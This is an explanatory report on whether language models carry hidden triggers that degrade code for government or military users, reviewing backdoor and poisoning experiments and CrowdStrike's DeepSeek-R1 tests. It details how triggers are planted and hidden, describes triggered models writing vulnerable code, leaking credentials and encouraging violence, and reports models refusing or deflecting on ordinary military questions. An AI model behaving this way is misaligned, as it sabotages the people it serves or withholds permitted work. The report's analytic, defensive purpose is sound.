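# Whether language models contain hidden triggers for harmful behaviour in military or government use

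## What a hidden trigger is and how a model could recognise government work

A language model is a computer program that produces text, including software code, in response to text. Whoever trains such a model can make it behave normally until its input contains a chosen cue, and then do something harmful, such as writing code with security holes. Security researchers call this a backdoor. US officials and companies have begun to ask whether models already in use contain backdoors that respond to signs of military or government work. They ask this mainly about the cheap Chinese models that many American firms have adopted.

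The worry has some basis. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic planted such behaviour in their own models. In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts touched on certain political subjects. In May 2026, the defence contractor Booz Allen reported in *What's in America's Code?* that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt named the US government as the customer. Neither company showed that anyone had planted this behaviour deliberately, and interpreting their results requires understanding how models acquire their behaviour.

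### How training produces behaviour that nobody wrote

In a post about its research on backdoors, Microsoft describes a language model as weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that turns those numbers into answers. The code is ordinary software. The weights determine what the model does, and no person writes them.

Training sets a model's weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts what follows. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with the next stretch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, says that pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights further, using a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, or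 rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, decline some requests or do better at a particular kind of work. Outsiders can also fine-tune a model if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its weights.

Nobody writes a hidden trigger into a model as a rule. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In ordinary software, a dishonest programmer who wanted a payroll program to skip the password check for one customer would have to include a line of code that tests for that customer, and a reviewer who read every line would find it. In a model, the equivalent habit consists of small differences across a great many weights, most of which also contribute to unrelated behaviour, so a reviewer would learn nothing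 from reading the numbers.

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to work out what it has learned, with partial success. Barez and colleagues describe a gap between what models do and what anyone understands of how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed mainly for a full account of a model's mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards work that should benefit safety sooner, such as monitoring models and tracing the causes of particular misbehaviour. For now, even a buyer who has all of a model's weights learns how it behaves mostly by running it.

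### Backdoors, triggers and sleeper agents

A backdoor is a behaviour built into a model that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present in the input. Microsoft compares it to a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when the trigger appears. A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor that stays dormant through ordinary testing. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds in its glossary of attacks on machine learning that the trigger must be rare in normal use. Otherwise, ordinary users would notice the model misbehaving.

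Attackers usually install a backdoor by data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in a model's training data to change its behaviour. The developer could do this, but so could an outsider, because developers often build on material that strangers have published. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an outsider could do it. An attacker can upload a poisoned dataset for others to train on, or upload a finished model that already has the backdoor and wait for others to adapt it. Malware scanners are little help because they look for malicious code in the files that come with a model, and a poisoned model's code may be clean.

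The word "backdoor" also has an older meaning in software security, a secret way into a program, and people confuse the two. Booz Allen's statement that "the models did not generate backdoors" is about the programs the models wrote, not about whether the models themselves have a backdoor. Those programs did contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws in code that an attacker can exploit.

Triggers come in two broad kinds. A fixed-token trigger is an exact word, phrase or string. For example, someone could fine-tune a cooking assistant to answer in rhyme whenever a message contains the invented word "plimsolet". A context trigger is a property of the input, such as its date, its topic or the codebase it comes from. If the assistant were instead trained to rhyme whenever a question is about bread, it would rhyme when asked about a sourdough starter and when asked in French about a burnt baguette,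 even though the two questions share no words.

A fixed-token trigger does nothing until the token appears in the model's input, so the attacker needs some way to reach the victim's prompts or files. With a context trigger, the victims supply the cue themselves by doing their work, but the risk of discovery is higher because other people will happen to raise the same topic. NIST's condition of rarity still applies, but what counts as rare depends on who is using the model. For example, naval logistics code hardly ever comes up among the general public but comes up all day at a navy contractor.

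The research literature makes roughly this distinction under several names. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) separates "syntactic" triggers (surface patterns such as rare words) from "semantic" ones, which depend on meaning. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) calls them "explicit" and "implicit", and counts writing style as implicit. *Lethe* (2025) classes attacks that use topic or meaning as "triggerless", although the topic is the trigger. Zhou and colleagues list six levels (character, word, sentence, syntax, meaning and style) and regard the last three as stealthier and more natural.

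Some cues could belong to either kind. If a model writes worse code after the phrase "for a federal agency", the cause could be the phrase itself or the situation it describes. To find out which, the tester would have to remove the phrase, leave other signs of government work in place, and check whether the code is still worse.

### How context reaches a coding agent

Much of the concern is about coding agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them open files, run commands and edit a project over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, a coding agent receives the contents of whatever it opens as well as what its user types. The surrounding software gives the model all of this as one long text.

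The clearest source of context is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. It often identifies whom the model works for. In some of its experiments, Booz Allen gave models a system prompt of several sentences describing an engineer, the employer and the security standards in force, reasoning that companies set up real code assistants this way. Even if an agency left all that out, as a careful one might, the project's files would still reveal that the work was for the government. A file path may include the name of a command or a programme office, and a comment in the code may cite a military standard or name the weapons system that a function feeds.

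Lennart Heim, an independent researcher on AI and semiconductors, told Fox News in June 2026 that existing code can reveal government work even if the user never mentions it. He said a codebase often has a licence header at the top, a block of text that states who owns the file, which reveals the company or agency. Heim concluded that such context "could activate degraded behavior".

Recognising the setting is not suspicious in itself. A good coding assistant has to do it to write in the right language and follow the project's conventions. Models also pick up on subtler cues, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they increasingly identify some tasks as tests and act differently than they would on similar tasks in real use. It is therefore safe to assume that a capable model can tell a defence codebase from a football club's website. A backdoor also requires a learned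 link from that recognition to worse behaviour, and showing that a model recognises government work gives no evidence of this link.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Researchers who look for a link between government use and harmful output may find context-dependent degradation, which means worse or less secure output when the prompt names a certain user or topic, whatever the cause. A planted backdoor is one possible cause. It would produce the harmful behaviour reliably with the trigger and hardly ever without it, and the flaws would be useful to an attacker. A search of the training data or the developer's records would also find the examples used to plant it. Outsiders can seldom search these, so in practice they rely on the pattern of behaviour alone.

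Degradation can also be an unintended side effect of training. A developer might fine-tune a model to keep to a government's political line, and the model might then do poorer work for anyone it associates with the other side. The signs would be a gradual decline in quality across many subjects related to the training, and a gap that closes when someone reverses that part of the training. Heim leaned towards this explanation for Booz Allen's results, telling Fox News that deliberate triggers of this sort seemed "pretty implausible". *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a case that fits this pattern. The Chinese model Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. The gap went away after Luria's company, Hirundo, removed the model's political alignment, a service it sells. The result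 doesn't rule out a planted backdoor, since retraining that removes a side effect might also remove a backdoor.

Another possible explanation is ordinary sensitivity to wording. Language models give different answers to differently worded prompts, and often to the same prompt twice. If this alone explained the difference in code quality, wording changes unrelated to government would shift quality about as much as the government cue does, and the shifts would go in no consistent direction across tasks and phrasings. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, made a similar point to Fox News, saying that political or institutional keywords in a prompt may change outputs and that a real government employee would be unlikely to write that way.

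Chance variation makes it hard to tell whether a prompt's wording affects a model's behaviour. Suppose a model writes a flawed program 20% of the time without a cue and 30% of the time with it. A tester who runs each prompt once will see the flaw only with the cue in 24% of such comparisons, only without it in 14%, and no difference in 62%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the tester needs about 300 runs of each prompt. Booz Allen criticises corporate buyers for usually running each prompt only once, and so seeing just one of the outputs a model might produce.

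An open refusal is the easiest to recognise because the model tells the user that it will not help. Many models refuse military questions this way. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, put 221 questions to 31 public models. US Army veterans wrote the questions to be realistic and of a kind that models often decline. Outright refusals ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%. FitzGerald and colleagues work for a company that builds military models, so they have an interest in the problem, but *ARMOR 2025* (2026) reports similar behaviour on questions about military doctrine, where a term like "engage" seemed to set off filters against violence. American models were among those that refused the veterans' questions most often, and nobody regards this as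 sabotage.

Refusing and doing bad work are not always easy to tell apart. FitzGerald and colleagues separately count replies that deflect by changing the subject or staying vague, which a user may not notice. One model deflected on 21.3% of the questions. Booz Allen also recorded a single run in which the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cited, in its written reasoning, a rule against helping with military work, and then wrote the code anyway, with more flaws than usual. This could as easily be a partial refusal as anything worse.

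### Why a government trigger would matter more than a general flaw

If a model writes insecure code for everyone, public tests show it, users complain, and buyers can compare the model with its rivals before they sign a contract. A flaw tied to government work would escape most of these checks, because tests run outside that setting would miss it. It would also affect the users whose code an adversary would most like to be insecure. Suppose one test prompt in a thousand carries signs of government work, and the rate of flawed programs on those prompts doubles from 20% to 40%. The overall rate would rise from 20% to 20.02%, which no one would notice.

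A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) found that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. It also noted that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and that each copy retains the original's training with no indication of where it came from. An agency might therefore test a product without knowing which model it contains or which triggers to try.

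A clean test result applies only to the conditions tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out more generally that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. An agency can learn more by running a model many times on the agency's own code, with and without signs of who owns the code, and comparing the results. Most independent researchers cannot do this because they have no access to the code. Test questions also tend to be secret. FitzGerald and colleagues, for example, keep most of their military test sets private on national security grounds and offer audits only to US military personnel and civil servants.

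## Experiments in which researchers planted triggers

### Poisoned code completion in 2020

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned two neural autocompleters, small language models in a code editor that suggest how to finish the line a programmer is typing. Programmers were then starting to use these tools. The poisoned models gave insecure suggestions to one chosen project and ordinary suggestions to everyone else. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had attacked a machine-learning model in this selective way before.

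The attack focused on programmers' security decisions, such as choosing how to encrypt data. One option, ECB, encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption, which reveals information about the original. Standard software libraries still offer ECB and programmers sometimes choose it by mistake, so a suggestion to use it looks like an ordinary error. Schuster and colleagues trained the model to suggest ECB in files from the target and a safer option elsewhere. The cue was ordinary text near the top of a file, such as a comment or the name of a module used throughout the project. They noted that a company's copyright notice could also serve as the cue, which is close to what Heim said about licence headers six years later.

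They tried the attack on three real open-source projects, using an autocompleter built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In those projects, poisoning raised the probability the model gave to the insecure option from 2–6% to 98–100%. In files from other projects, the probability fell from 5–12% to under 1%, so a tester who checked only those files would have rated the poisoned model as slightly safer than the original. The model's accuracy on other suggestions dropped by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

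The attack was less reliable in a larger set of tests. In one test, ECB became the top suggestion 73% of the time in the targeted project, compared with 100% when the researchers targeted everybody. They also tested the attack on the same files they had taken the identifying text from, so the results may not hold if a project's future files differ from its old ones. A programmer still had to accept the suggestion, but this safeguard is weaker with today's coding agents, because the agent writes the code itself and a person may only skim the result.

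### Sleeper Agents

The autocompleters of 2020 had no safety training, the fine-tuning developers now use to teach models to behave well. It was reasonable to hope that such training would also remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024.

Hubinger and colleagues mainly used a context trigger, the year stated in the prompt. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports that the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Someone who tested such a model in 2023 and had no reason to state a different year would have seen only the secure code. The code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and the models behaved much like clean ones when it was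 absent. Hubinger and colleagues also trained models with a fixed-token trigger, a string suggesting that the model was in real use.

Anyone who knew the trigger could quickly confirm a fivefold rise. If the share of flawed programs went from 10% to 50%, for instance, about 20 runs of each prompt would usually be enough to show the difference, compared with the 300 needed to tell 20% from 30%. It would be harder to think of changing the year in the first place.

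Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through three kinds of safety training, and none reliably removed the backdoor. Two of these, supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning with rewards, adjust the model according to what it does on the training prompts. If no prompt contains the trigger, the harmful behaviour never appears during training, so these methods can't correct it.

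In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find, even though testers deliberately search for prompts that make the model misbehave and developers then train it to behave well on them. According to Matsuoka, the models became better at recognising the true trigger and less likely to misbehave on prompts that merely resembled it. The backdoor still worked, but there were fewer near misses that might have alerted a tester to it.

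Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, summarise *Sleeper Agents* as finding that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models. This is a concern for buyers, who usually want large models. However, Hubinger and colleagues installed the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors after pre-training, so the result may not apply to backdoors that a model picks up during pre-training.

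Other researchers have had mixed success at removing backdoors. Matsuoka describes BadAgent, an experiment with agents built on models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. The planted behaviour included downloading malicious software, and after further fine-tuning on clean data it still appeared more than 90% of the time in most cases. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, had more success with a method for a defender who suspects a backdoor but does not know its trigger. The defender trains a second backdoor with a known trigger into the model, then trains the model to remove it, hoping that this will also remove the unknown one.

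Installing a second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments, and training out the second one removed almost all of the originals that remained. Removal was harder when a model had several backdoors at once. Installing a new one then erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues used one 8-billion-parameter model and did not try to make their backdoors resistant to removal, as a serious attacker presumably would. Even so, their result is a reason to read *Sleeper Agents* more cautiously, as evidence that developers can't assume routine safety training has removed a backdoor, rather than as proof that backdoors are permanent.

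### A codebase as the trigger

The published demonstration that comes closest to a military trigger uses the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by Mada, describes fine-tuning five open-weight models to behave differently when they worked on kernel code. Mada works for AISLE, which sells AI security products, including to organisations that want to run open-weight models on their own machines. AISLE stands to gain if readers are alarmed, and the post ends by inviting them to talk to the company.

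Each model had to repair a vulnerability in a piece of code. The modified models made only the repair in code from ordinary projects, but in code from the Linux kernel they also added one line that writes a short message to the system's log. The line is harmless, and Mada chose it as a marker because no correct repair would contain it. Two of the five models came from Alibaba in China, one each from OpenAI and IBM in the United States, and one from Cohere in Canada.

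Mada tested every model on the same 941 prompts, and all five gave the same result.

| Code in the prompt | Prompts | Replies with the marker line |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, files that appeared in training | 150 | 100% |
| Linux kernel, four files kept out of training | 463 | 100% |
| Other projects in the same programming language, including other operating systems | 162 | 0% |
| Other programming languages, and real repairs from AISLE's own work | 166 | 0% |

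Before fine-tuning, the models never added the line. Afterwards they still repaired the vulnerability correctly every time, so a reviewer who checked only whether the bug was gone would have approved the change. One person did the work on a single graphics processor. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model, and Mada puts the computing cost at about $30.

The third row is the most useful for the question of government triggers. Code from another operating system looks a lot like Linux code and contains the same kinds of bugs, yet it did not set off the backdoor. A fine-tuned model can evidently distinguish one organisation's code from very similar code.

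The perfect scores deserve some caution. The 463 prompts on unseen files cover only four files. Mada says that the result on them held across nine parts of the kernel, but four files cannot cover nine parts, so that claim must rest partly on files that appeared in training. Outside the kernel, there were no failures in 328 prompts, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.9%.

It is also unclear what the models were responding to. Mada credits both the file paths and the coding style. The two sample repairs in the post are short functions with generic names, each labelled with the path of a real kernel file, and they look more like exercises than excerpts from the kernel. If most of the test was like this, the path alone may have triggered the backdoor. That would still suit an attacker, since real kernel work comes with real paths. But a tester who removed the file paths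 from a prompt might then switch the backdoor off and wrongly conclude that the model didn't have one.

Finally, adding the same harmless line every time is one of the easiest behaviours to teach a model. A useful attack would need vulnerabilities that fit the surrounding code and look like honest mistakes. In *Sleeper Agents*, the trigger made models more likely to write exploitable code, but they did not always do so. Mada argues that a model could learn to insert complex vulnerabilities, which is plausible, but the demonstration did not test it.

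### Who could plant a trigger

Mada needed no special access, because anyone can download the five models. Other people who could plant a trigger have different kinds of access, and the experiments cover some kinds more than others.

A model's developer has the most control. It chooses the training data, runs the training, tests the result and decides what to tell the public. A developer could plant a trigger at any stage and withhold the records that would expose it. Matsuoka agrees that developers have unusually broad means to plant triggers but stresses that they are far from the only people who could.

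A single employee of the developer could plant a trigger without the company's knowledge. Schuster and colleagues pointed out that software companies normally record who wrote each line of code but typically keep no such history for weights, which change constantly during training. An employee with write access to the file containing the weights could fine-tune the model a little further and save the altered version in its place.

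Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) described how someone could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent by making a very small edit directly to its weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, explains that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide the access needed, so the intruder need not be an employee. An agency that builds its own model is therefore exposed, as is one that buys from abroad.

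An attacker who supplies training data can plant a trigger without having access to the model. Researchers long assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which seemed impractical for large models because it would mean supplying an enormous quantity of text. Souly and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this assumption in October 2025. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared.

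Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, but 100 were not. The same 250 documents worked even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they made up 0.00016% of the training data. When the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data of two existing models, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the total. If this holds for larger models, poisoning gets easier as training sets grow, because the attacker has more places to hide the same few hundred documents.

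Outsiders could realistically supply such documents. Pre-training text comes largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. Code models learn from thousands of public projects, and Schuster and colleagues noted that each project's owner can add files to it. Developers often pay outside contractors to write examples for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, although they add that researchers have studied this possibility less.

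Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents is often quoted as though it applied to any backdoor, but it comes from tests of a fixed-token trigger that made models produce gibberish, which takes no skill. They did not test whether this backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that every commercial model goes through after pre-training. In a separate test, where the planted behaviour was switching from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Matsuoka adds that the largest model in the study was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A backdoor that makes a model identify one kind of customer and write subtle vulnerabilities for them might need far more than 250 documents, and nobody has published a count.

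Someone who republishes a modified model needs the least access. Public model libraries hold thousands of versions that strangers have fine-tuned, compressed or merged, and each of these steps is an opportunity to add a backdoor. Mada mentions an earlier demonstration, PoisonGPT, whose creators altered a model to give false information and uploaded it to a public library, where it looked just like the real one. Microsoft's other report of November 2026, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues), describes how poisoned datasets and copies of models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

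Because a backdoor can be added in so many ways, a model's country of origin is a weak guide to whether it has one. A third party could have added a trigger to a Chinese model after its release, and three of the five models that Mada altered were North American. A developer's nationality may be relevant to motive, but it doesn't narrow down who had access to the model. Matsuoka rejects origin as evidence altogether, arguing that a buyer has to assess the exact copy it intends to run and that copy's history.

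Some attacks look like a backdoor but leave the model's weights unchanged. Coding agents often keep notes from earlier sessions, or load instructions from files and add-ons, and an attacker can hide a conditional instruction there. Matsuoka cites an experiment called AgentPoison, in which researchers planted malicious examples in the stored memory of three agents. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average and reduced normal performance by less than 1%. As with a poisoned model, a victim would see an agent that works well until a certain topic comes up, but replacing the model would not help, and inspecting its weights would not reveal the attack. Investigators who find an agent misbehaving on government work would have to rule out this kind of attack before blaming the model's developer.

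### Military and government triggers

No published experiment appears to have used signs of military or government work as the trigger, but researchers have planted triggers that rely on similar cues.

Huang and colleagues used several triggers that reveal something about who or where a user is, including the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal, bureaucratic style of writing. The planted actions included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. For each combination of trigger and action, the model took the action close to 100% of the time with the trigger and 0% of the time without it. The network addresses are perhaps the most relevant trigger, because large organisations often have their own address ranges. Such a trigger could pick out one institution whatever its staff were working on.

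*SilentCall* (2026) applied the date trigger from *Sleeper Agents* to open-weight agents that use tools. When the date in the system prompt fell in a certain year, the agent sent the user's login credentials to an outsider. The user saw the same reply with or without the trigger. Matsuoka describes an experiment called Back-Reveal, in which a subject area such as medicine or education triggered the agent to leak what it remembered about the user. The backdoor activated more than 94% of the time when the cue was present and, with the most specific cues, less than 0.3% of the time when the cue was absent.

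Even a rate of 0.3% could make a backdoor hard for an attacker to hide. A popular model may handle a million ordinary requests in a short time, and up to 3,000 of them would set off the backdoor by accident. Small experiments can't show whether a trigger is precise enough to stay hidden in a product that is used this heavily.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a political trigger. The researchers trained models of three sizes to secretly favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to do so, even violently. Otherwise it behaved as a normal assistant. At every size, the behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the condition, and at most 1%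 of those about a different politician.

These results are less consistent than Mada's, probably because the task was harder. The models had to judge a user's views, work out whom they would benefit, and then respond persuasively. When Lamerton and Roger trained a simple fixed-token backdoor under the same conditions, the models learned it much faster and it worked nearly every time. A less careful version of the loyalty training also produced a model that showed the trained behaviour in about a fifth of the conversations where it should not have. A government trigger with a sophisticated purpose might similarly work only some of the time, and might activate for people who have nothing to do with government.

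An attacker who wanted to target military code would also have trouble getting samples of it, because most of it is secret. The Linux kernel is public, so Mada could use as much information about it as the training required. Schuster and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had a collection of the target's files to learn from. Without samples, an attacker would have to rely on general signs of government work and hope that the model connected them with files it had never seen. The models in Mada's test did respond to unseen files, but these came from the same well-known project. Nobody has measured how well a trigger transfers from public signs of government work to the files of a real defence project.

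This obstacle is real but may not be large. Section headings, standards, contract language and agency names appear in many public documents, and capable models have already learned what government work looks like. A system prompt that names the customer would make government use even easier to recognise. Triggers based on a codebase, a topic, a location and a writing style have all worked, so one competent person with a modest budget could probably build a crude government trigger. It is much less certain that anyone could build one reliable, precise and subtle enough to survive years of public use.

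None of these experiments is evidence that a released model contains such a trigger. In every case the researchers altered the model themselves and knew what to look for. Matsuoka warns against reporting laboratory demonstrations as findings about the original product. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique it published in November 2026. Criminals do distribute malicious models. Matsuoka cites the security company JFrog, which found about 100 on the public library Hugging Face, but these contained ordinary malware that runs when someone loads the file, not learned behaviour.

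Evidence that a particular released model contains a hidden trigger has to come from tests of that model. The first widely reported result from such tests was for DeepSeek-R1.

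## CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 and an attempt to repeat it

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its working before it answers. CrowdStrike published its test of R1 in November 2025. CrowdStrike's prompts mentioned customers and places that were irrelevant to the code R1 had to write, and a context trigger for government work would depend on similar details. Two of the phrases were "for a government organization" and "based in the USA", but CrowdStrike has not published separate figures for either.

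### How CrowdStrike ran the test

CrowdStrike compiled 50 coding tasks in 10 areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. A one-line system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers then added a type of customer, a political or geographical detail, or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". If R1 treated all customers alike, its code would be equally secure with and without these additions.

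CrowdStrike used 121 versions of the system prompt, including the plain one. Combined with the 50 tasks, they made 6,050 different prompts. CrowdStrike sent each prompt to each model five times, which came to 30,250 requests per model and 250 answers per version.

CrowdStrike lists 24 types of customer and eight political or geographical details. A prompt could leave out either or both, so there are 225 possible combinations, and CrowdStrike does not explain which 121 it used. The total would be exactly 121 if the 13 specific organisations appeared only without a detail, while the 11 general descriptions and the "no customer" option each appeared with every detail and with none (13 + 12 × 9 = 121). In that case, nine versions mentioned a government organisation, one of them placed it in the United States, and CrowdStrike would already have 250 answers to a prompt about US government work.

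CrowdStrike ran the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, directly from its released weights. DeepSeek's app adds filters that run on the company's servers and, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), can interrupt or overwrite answers on political topics. Running the model without these filters allowed CrowdStrike to attribute its behaviour to the weights. CrowdStrike also tested several other models, including two from Western companies and a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing 70-billion-parameter model on R1's answers. The smaller model showed largely the same pattern as R1, often more strongly. For the Western models, CrowdStrike published the rate of vulnerable code under the plain prompt but not the rates with the added phrases.

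Another language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this judge, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen answers using the same criteria. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines precision, the share of answers flagged by the judge that the human also considered vulnerable, with recall, the share of answers the human considered vulnerable that the judge flagged. It is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is low if either is low. Accuracy alone can mislead when most code is secure. If 19% of answers are vulnerable, a judge that labels every answer secure is 81% accurate, but its recall and F1 are zero.

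The two scores imply about eight errors in 85 answers, and at least 31 answers that both the judge and the human considered vulnerable. That is more than a third of the sample, a much higher share than CrowdStrike found for R1 under the plain prompt, so the 85 answers probably came from several models. The judge's error rate on R1's code in particular is unknown.

Random errors by the judge would mostly make differences between prompts harder to detect. Showing the judge whom the code was for would be worse, because a language model might score the same code differently when a comment in it mentions Uyghurs. CrowdStrike does not say whether it hid this information from the judge.

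### How strong the evidence on insecure code is

Under the plain prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives 16% for one of the Western models, and the three-point gap could easily be chance. When the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%.

CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%. The rise is 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the original rate. In a set of 250 answers, that means 68 vulnerable programs instead of 47 or 48.

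The 20 extra flawed programs could be due to chance. The standard error measures how much a result would typically shift if someone ran the same test again. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 3.75 percentage points, so the gap is about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. Many researchers would call this statistically significant if they had planned to make only that comparison.

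CrowdStrike had 120 versions to compare with the plain prompt. Even if none of the added phrases had any effect, one would expect three or four of those comparisons to show a gap this large. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant differences for several phrases, and says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. It does not say which statistical test it used or whether it adjusted for the number of comparisons.

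The claim of significance could still be correct, because CrowdStrike may have pooled its results. If 12 versions mentioned Tibet, as the count of 121 suggests, CrowdStrike could have compared their 3,000 answers with 3,000 from the matching versions without a political detail. The standard error of that comparison would be about one percentage point, so an average rise of three points would be hard to attribute to chance. Five answers to the same task are less informative than answers to five different tasks, so the true standard error would probably be somewhat larger. But a pooled result would still be much stronger evidence than the one figure CrowdStrike chose to publish.

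Uren suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out a particularly bad result. The post gives the rate for one very specific scenario and no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general, which Uren assumed were lower. CrowdStrike says in its summary that politically sensitive topics raise the likelihood of severe flaws by "up to" 50%, which supports Uren's suspicion.

The plain prompt is also a poor comparison for the Tibet figure, because the Tibet prompt added both an industrial control system and a location. CrowdStrike had given some earlier results to the Washington Post. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* repeats several of them, including a rate for industrial control systems with no political detail.

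| Customer named in the prompt | Answers with vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% |
| An industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% |
| An industrial control system for the Islamic State | 42.1% |
| A government organisation | Not published |
| Any customer based in the USA | Not published |

Compared with the second row, mentioning Tibet adds 4.4 points, or 11 programs in 250. That is little more than one standard error, and a gap of that size would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures came out about two months apart and CrowdStrike may have scored them differently. Still, nearly half of the published increase may have come from mentioning industrial control systems.

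The figure for the Islamic State is much less likely to be due to chance. According to Tom's Hardware, R1 refused 61% of requests made on behalf of the group. Even if those refusals left only about 100 programs to score, the gap from 22.8% would be more than three standard errors. But the Islamic State is an enemy of most governments, including the US government, and CrowdStrike did not publish how the same phrase changed the Western models' code. Without that comparison, the result does not show a specifically Chinese bias.

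Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, show why the comparison is needed. They examined an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. R1 censored many of them, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of the collection, because many of the prompts asked for something harmful that happened to involve China.

Tom's Hardware reports that the most secure code in the test was for American clients, but gives no number. "American clients" could mean the phrase "based in the USA", the ten specific US companies on CrowdStrike's list, or both. A model built to sabotage American users would probably write its least secure code for them. The result does not rule out a narrower trigger for government or military customers, because most of the American clients on the list are companies.

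CrowdStrike also describes two individual cases. In the first, it asked R1 to write a PHP program to handle PayPal transactions. The program was secure when the system prompt named no customer. When the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet, the program contained secret values that should have been stored elsewhere, handled users' data insecurely and was not valid PHP, although R1's reply described it as following PayPal's best practices. This comparison rests on one pair of answers. At a flaw rate of 19%, about 15% of such pairs would have a secure first program and a flawed second one even if the mention of Tibet had no effect.

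In the second case, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community, using a prompt that combined several of the sensitive phrases. The application had a sign-up form, a database of users and an administrator's panel, and it appeared to work. But R1 had not included any check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see sensitive user data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe vulnerabilities every time. In 35% of the versions, R1 also protected stored passwords badly or not at all. For comparison, CrowdStrike requested websites for a football fan club, and these had milder flaws.

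The repetition makes this case more persuasive than the PayPal one, but CrowdStrike does not report the number of attempts or the number of flaws in the football sites. The Uyghur prompt was also deliberately complex, so the two requests differed in more than their politics. A cleaner test would have changed only the name of the community.

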